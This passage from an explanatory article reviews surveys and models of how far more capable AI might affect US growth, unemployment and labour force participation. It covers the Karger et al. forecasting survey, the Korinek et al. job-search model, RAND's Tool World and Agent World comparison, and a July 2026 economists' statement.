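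| Productivity and jobs | Productivity by exposure to AI, unemployment and participation by age, layoffs and job openings in the information sector |

In July 2026 they saw rapid progress in the first two rows but no broad change in the third. They took this as a sign that the economy was still building up AI rather than being transformed by it. They name three developments that might signal a larger shift: a lasting change in employment among groups exposed to AI, a link between AI investment and productivity gains, and a widening gap in productivity growth between industries with high and low exposure.

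The productivity gap between exposed industries and others is probably the most useful measure for judging what AI can do, but these industries may differ for reasons unrelated to AI. The information sector could also widen the gap by selling more AI. Faster growth in finance and professional services would be better evidence, because those industries mostly buy AI rather than sell it. Even there, statistics could miss part of the gain. If an accounting firm becomes twice as efficient and halves its prices, its income stays the same, and statisticians who infer output from income may record no improvement.

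## What forecasters and models expect if AI becomes far more capable

Most firms still use AI lightly, so current statistics are weak evidence of what much more capable AI would do. Researchers have also asked experts to imagine such AI and modeled an economy that has it.

### A survey with three scenarios

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Respondents took about eight hours each, between October 2025 and February 2026. They considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

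- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can write a literature review as well as a good PhD student and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and clerk, finishes years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

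An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people. The scenarios did not specify how widely people would use the AI, and according to the instructions, regulation or social norms could delay adoption.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Everyone then forecast the economy based on their overall view of the future and under each of the three scenarios. The table gives each group's median forecasts overall and under the rapid scenario. Growth is the yearly average for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049.

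| Group | Growth to 2030, overall | Growth to 2030, rapid AI | Growth to 2050, overall | Growth to 2050, rapid AI | Participation in 2050, overall | Participation in 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 percent | 3.3 percent | 2.5 percent | 3.5 percent | 58 percent | 55 percent |
| AI experts | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 3.0 percent | 5.3 percent | 60 percent | 54 percent |
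| Superforecasters | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 2.5 percent | 4.0 percent | 58 percent | 55 percent |
| Public | 2.4 percent | 3.5 percent | 2.8 percent | 4.5 percent | 60 percent | 58 percent |

Even with rapid AI progress, no group's median growth forecast is close to 20 or 30 percent. The economists' 3.5 percent would still make the US economy 25 percent bigger by 2050 than in their overall forecast, at 54.7 trillion dollars instead of 43.7 trillion.

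Economists expected a bigger change in labor force participation, a fall from about 62 percent at the time of the survey to 55 percent. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. Yet the economists' median unemployment rate for 2050 with rapid AI was only 6 percent, compared with 8 percent for AI experts. The economists therefore seem to expect most people who lose their jobs to stop looking for work.

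Policy could affect labor force participation as much as AI. Economists predicted that a basic income of 1,000 dollars a month would lower participation by 2 percentage points in 2030. Their forecasts for that year under slow and rapid AI progress differ by 2.2 points.

The uncertainty around these medians is large. If AI advances rapidly, the economists' typical 80 percent range for growth to 2050 runs from 1 to 7 percent. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' individual forecasts and got about a one in seven chance that participation would be below 45 percent.

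According to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), these will be the best estimates available for some time. But they come from a small, self-selected group. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 finished the survey and 121 met the criteria for inclusion. Only two were from the list of well-known economists. The forecasts of AI progress may also have become outdated quickly, since a separate panel in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario a higher probability, although its economic forecasts were similar.

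### Whether experts disagree about AI or about economics

In an earlier review of published forecasts, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Cunningham (2025) concluded that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. On that view, someone who expects 2 percent growth and someone who expects 20 percent would largely agree about the effects of any given AI.

Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the economists' forecasts, a standard measure of their spread, into parts. For growth to 2030, the parts were as follows.

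| Source of the spread | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7 percent |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1 percent |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9 percent |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3 percent |

Disagreement about AI's effects accounts for about 50 times as much of the spread in forecasts as disagreement about its progress. For participation in 2050, disagreement about effects accounts for 39.7 percent of the spread and disagreement about progress for 0.2 percent. Most of the spread comes from individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts.

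The 0.3 percent is weaker evidence against Cunningham than it looks. A quarter of the economists gave rapid AI a chance of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. This disagreement hardly affects their growth forecasts because they expect rapid AI to add only about one percentage point to growth. Raising its probability from 6.7 to 20 percent therefore raises expected growth by 0.13 points. If they thought rapid AI would add 20 points, the same change in probability would raise expected growth by 2.7 points.

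The result reflects the views of people who mostly expect even very capable AI to have moderate effects. Karger and colleagues concede that their sample may not include the most extreme views in the AI industry. They also note that two people who both assume "rapid" AI progress could picture different systems, so some of the apparent disagreement about economics may be about AI itself.

### Cunningham's objection

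Cunningham finds the forecasts for the rapid scenario hard to believe. He thinks the scenario is close to his definition of AGI, which is AI that can do every task people can. It also describes 2030, which leaves another 20 years for AI to improve. Yet the economists expect growth to 2050 to be only about 1.5 percentage points higher than with slow AI. In his own calculation, the number of AI workers doubles every year, and output soon doubles almost as fast.

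One reply is that "most tasks" does not mean "every task", and the difference matters a great deal in bottleneck models because growth stays moderate until machines do nearly everything. The scenario also requires AI to be only as cheap as people, and it does not specify how many AI workers there would be, so Cunningham's yearly doubling is an extra assumption.

The respondents may have pictured even weaker AI. Karger and colleagues report that people who departed from the scenario's wording usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. An economist who pictured highly capable software but limited robots would have good reason to forecast moderate growth.

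The economists' written reasons show which other replies they had in mind. The one they gave most often was slow and uneven diffusion, with comparisons to electricity, cars and personal computers. Their numbers agree. With rapid AI, they expected people to use generative AI for 24 percent of working hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the same team, lists other common reasons:

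- Human labour would remain a bottleneck in some industries.
- Power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build.
- An ageing population, less immigration, trade wars and climate change would hold growth back.
- No developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth.

Karger and colleagues mention regulation as something economists disagreed about, but it is not among the main reasons in this summary. Cunningham responds that regulation would have to hold output further and further below its potential.

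Some of these reasons are weaker than others. An ageing population slows growth by reducing the number of workers, but that should matter much less if machines can do most of the work. The lack of a precedent is also weak evidence, since there is no precedent for the AI in the scenario either. Karger and colleagues suspect that respondents may have stuck too closely to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently next to the questions.

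Some economists thought rapid AI could also lower GDP, through unrest, war or people leaving work. That may be why the low end of their typical range for growth to 2030 rises only from 1.0 percent overall to 1.2 percent with rapid AI, while the high end rises from 4.0 to 5.5 percent.

A rough calculation can test whether diffusion and bottlenecks together could reconcile the forecast with the scenario. Suppose actual output closes half of its gap to potential output in 20 years, as in Cunningham's diffusion example. If AI has made the economy 25 percent larger by 2050, full use would make it about 50 percent larger. With strong bottlenecks (an elasticity of substitution of 0.3), AI would produce roughly that gain by doing 60 percent of the economy's work for free.

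Sixty percent is a fair reading of "most", so the economists' forecast is not absurd. But it requires slow adoption, strong bottlenecks and almost no improvement in AI's abilities after 2030. If AI did 90 percent of the work by 2050, the economy would be about 85 percent larger by the same calculation. So Cunningham is right that the median forecast looks low for a technology that keeps improving for 20 years, and it would be very hard to defend for AI that can do every task.

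### A model of AI and jobs to 2030

Korinek and colleagues use a model to set out each step from capable AI to a growth rate, which surveys of this kind don't show. The AI company Anthropic published their paper through its Anthropic Institute. They offer three scenarios to illustrate what different assumptions imply, and don't attach probabilities to them.

In their model, AI directly affects the roughly 62 percent of workers in cognitive occupations such as management, professional, sales and office work. It does not directly affect the rest, including builders and electricians, because the model leaves out advances in robotics.

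All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026. AI can affect 14 percent of the economy's work, and people use it for a tenth of that, so AI is involved in 1.4 percent of all work. The table shows each scenario's assumptions for the start of 2030 and what follows from them.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | | | |
| Work that AI can affect | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
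| Part of that work for which people use AI | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
| Part of AI's work that it does alone | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| New human tasks for every 100 that AI takes over | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | 1.6 percent higher | 8.3 percent higher | 32 percent higher |
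| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9 percent | 4.5 percent | 17.9 percent |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |
| Labour share | 59 percent | 56 percent | 45 percent |

Without AI, growth in the model is 2 percent and unemployment is 3.8 percent. The modest scenario therefore adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a percentage point to unemployment, changes too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

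The difference in output comes mainly from the first three assumptions, which the model multiplies together. The gain in total factor productivity is approximately

0.6 × (share of work AI can affect) × (share of that done with AI) × (gain, in logarithms)

where 0.6 is labour's share of income. In the modest scenario this is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.7 percent. In the extreme one it is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 14 percent, which is 20 times as much. None of the three inputs differs by more than a factor of three. GDP rises by more than productivity does because investors also build more capital, over half as much again in the extreme scenario.

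Hardly any of the growth comes from AI speeding up research. New ideas raise output by well under 1 percent even in the extreme scenario, partly because the model leaves out the loop in which better AI helps build better AI. Korinek and colleagues consider this part of their estimate a lower limit.

### How displaced workers look for jobs

Unemployment in the model depends on how quickly other employers can absorb the people who lose cognitive work. Each month goes roughly as follows:

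1. AI reduces the number of cognitive workers that firms want at the current wage. The wage starts to fall, but in a year it closes only half of the gap to the level at which everyone would keep a job.
2. Firms first let their staff shrink as people quit, then lay off anyone they still don't want at that wage.
3. The unemployed apply for jobs in both groups, but searching outside their own group is less effective. In normal times it is 17 percent as effective as searching within it. Korinek and colleagues base this on US data in which about one in seven people who find a job change groups.
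4. Other employers need more workers because the economy is growing, but they advertise only some of the extra jobs each month.

In the extreme scenario, searching for work in the other group is only 4 percent as effective, because an accountant does not easily become an electrician and many accountants would be trying at once. Korinek and colleagues say that nobody can estimate this number well, because AI has not yet displaced enough people. They also assume that employers advertise the extra jobs faster in this scenario, half of them each month instead of a tenth, which partly offsets the harder search.

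The speed at which wages fall matters even more. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with different speeds and left the AI unchanged.

| How fast cognitive wages adjust | Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | Unemployment, cognitive workers | Unemployment, all workers | GDP, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 42 percent lower | 2.6 percent | 3.1 percent | 37 percent higher |
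| Half of the gap in a year | 12 percent lower | 17.9 percent | 11.9 percent | 32 percent higher |
| Half of the gap in about seven years | 3 percent higher | 24.0 percent | 15.2 percent | 29 percent higher |

With fully flexible wages, unemployment falls below its previous level, even though the same AI would otherwise leave nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed. But these workers earn 42 percent less than they would have, a loss that the unemployment rate doesn't measure.

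Workers' total pay can also fall sharply without extreme AI. Korinek and colleagues combined AI abilities and adoption from the substantial scenario with the extreme scenario's assumptions about automation, new tasks and job search, and assumed that capital was scarce. GDP was 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but total pay was lower by 4.3 percent of GDP.

Nobody in the model leaves the labour force, but the surveyed economists expected that many people would. The two forecasts of what happens to workers may therefore differ less than their unemployment rates do.

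Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. Until then, an economy heading for 15 percent growth looks much like one heading for 2.4 percent, so the statistics for 2026 cannot rule out the extreme scenario. But to reach it, AI's share of all work would have to rise from 1.4 to 30 percent in three and a half years, which would be extraordinarily fast compared with any earlier technology.

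### Comparing the model with the survey

Growth in the substantial scenario averages about 3.6 percent a year over the five years to 2030, close to the surveyed economists' median of 3.3 percent for the same period with rapid AI. People in that scenario use AI for 12 percent of all work, so the economists were in effect predicting that AI able to surpass people at most tasks would do roughly that share of the work by 2030. A share that small is plausible for the first few years but much less so for 2050.

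Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They asked what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it, how much time it would save and how long displaced workers would take to find a new job. They then put each person's answers into the model instead of asking people for a growth rate. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario.

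That implies average growth of about 3.6 percent a year, whereas the public gave 2.4 percent when Karger and colleagues asked directly. The comparison is loose because the samples and dates differ, but it suggests that people asked for a growth rate stay near the familiar 2 percent even if their beliefs about AI imply a higher one. The economists may have done the same.

### Assistants compared with autonomous AI

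*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, assumes far more capable AI and compares two imagined economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps people work and do research. In "Agent World", it can replace any worker or researcher, and firms can add AI workers by buying more computing power.

Sytsma ran the model many times with randomly chosen values for the uncertain inputs. Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6. By 2045 it was on average about 3.6 times as large. A steady 3.8-point lead would make it only about twice as large, so a few runs with explosive growth raised that average a lot.

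These figures seem low for AI that can replace anyone, but computing power limits how many AI workers can run. Sytsma varied the number of AI workers per unit of computing power by a factor of 1,000, and society's spending on computing power from 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP. In runs with little computing power and inefficient AI, there were too few AI workers to matter much. In about 2 percent of runs, Agent World even grew more slowly than Tool World. But when AI made up more than 90 percent of researchers, Agent World's growth advantage exceeded 15 percentage points a year by 2045.

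Sytsma assumes that AI is safe, that the economy adapts without friction and that governments do not get in the way, so the results are meant as an upper limit on the benefits. Because the model does not include job losses, its results are not evidence about unemployment.

Other models give much faster growth. With its default settings, a model built by Epoch AI produces growth of 23 percent in 2027, and growth usually still accelerates when much tighter bottlenecks are added. Epoch calls that forecast extremely unlikely and has added optional features to restrain it, such as investors who hesitate because they are unsure of the returns. Researchers have good reason to distrust a model that gives an absurd answer, but if they adjust it until growth looks reasonable, the results partly reflect what they already believed.

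### Whether any of this supports the word "must"

Most of the economists who took part in the survey do not think very capable AI must bring explosive growth or mass unemployment, but the survey cannot establish that they are right. Their answers are conditional forecasts, or judgements about what would probably happen if AI became far more capable. Nobody has seen an economy with general AI, so nobody can check how good these judgements are, and experts who studied the same history may share the same mistakes.

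Unlike a survey, a single consistent model with realistic assumptions could show that general AI need not bring either rapid growth or mass unemployment. It would have to include general AI and produce neither effect. None of the models above quite does this. The extreme scenario with flexible wages has low unemployment but very rapid growth. Some of Sytsma's runs combine general AI with slow growth, but they leave out unemployment. The modest scenario has neither effect, but its AI is far from general.

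The economists' median forecast for rapid AI comes closest, with moderate growth of 3.5 percent and unemployment of 6 percent. But it also includes a large fall in labor force participation, to 55 percent, a level last seen in the United States before large numbers of women entered paid work.

With Bayes' rule, these forecasts can also show how strongly slow growth would count as evidence against rapid AI having arrived. The economists' range for 2045–2049 implies a chance of a little under 60 percent that growth will be below 4 percent even if rapid AI arrived by 2030. If that chance is 90 percent without rapid AI, growth below 4 percent in the late 2040s would lower the probability that AI had become this capable from 14 percent to about 9 percent. The evidence would be much stronger for someone like Cunningham, who might put the chance of such slow growth with rapid AI at 5 percent, and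 the probability would then fall from 14 percent to about 1 percent.

### The economists' statement of July 2026

Economists who disagree about AI's likely effect can still agree that it is worth preparing for a large one. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence statement organised by Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026).

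The statement, as quoted in ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), warns that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". It adds that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, and that large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards are both possible. It calls for incentives, guardrails and institutions that steer AI towards complementing people. Its predictions are worded only with "may" and "could", and the "must" in its title refers to what leaders should do.

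That wording helps explain why Daron Acemoglu, whose 2024 estimate of AI's effect on productivity is one of the lowest, is among the signatories listed by The Decoder. A person can expect a small effect and still want governments to be ready for a large one. Korinek told Lichtenberg (2026) that economists were "driving in the fog" and that it was extraordinarily difficult to anticipate what would happen next.
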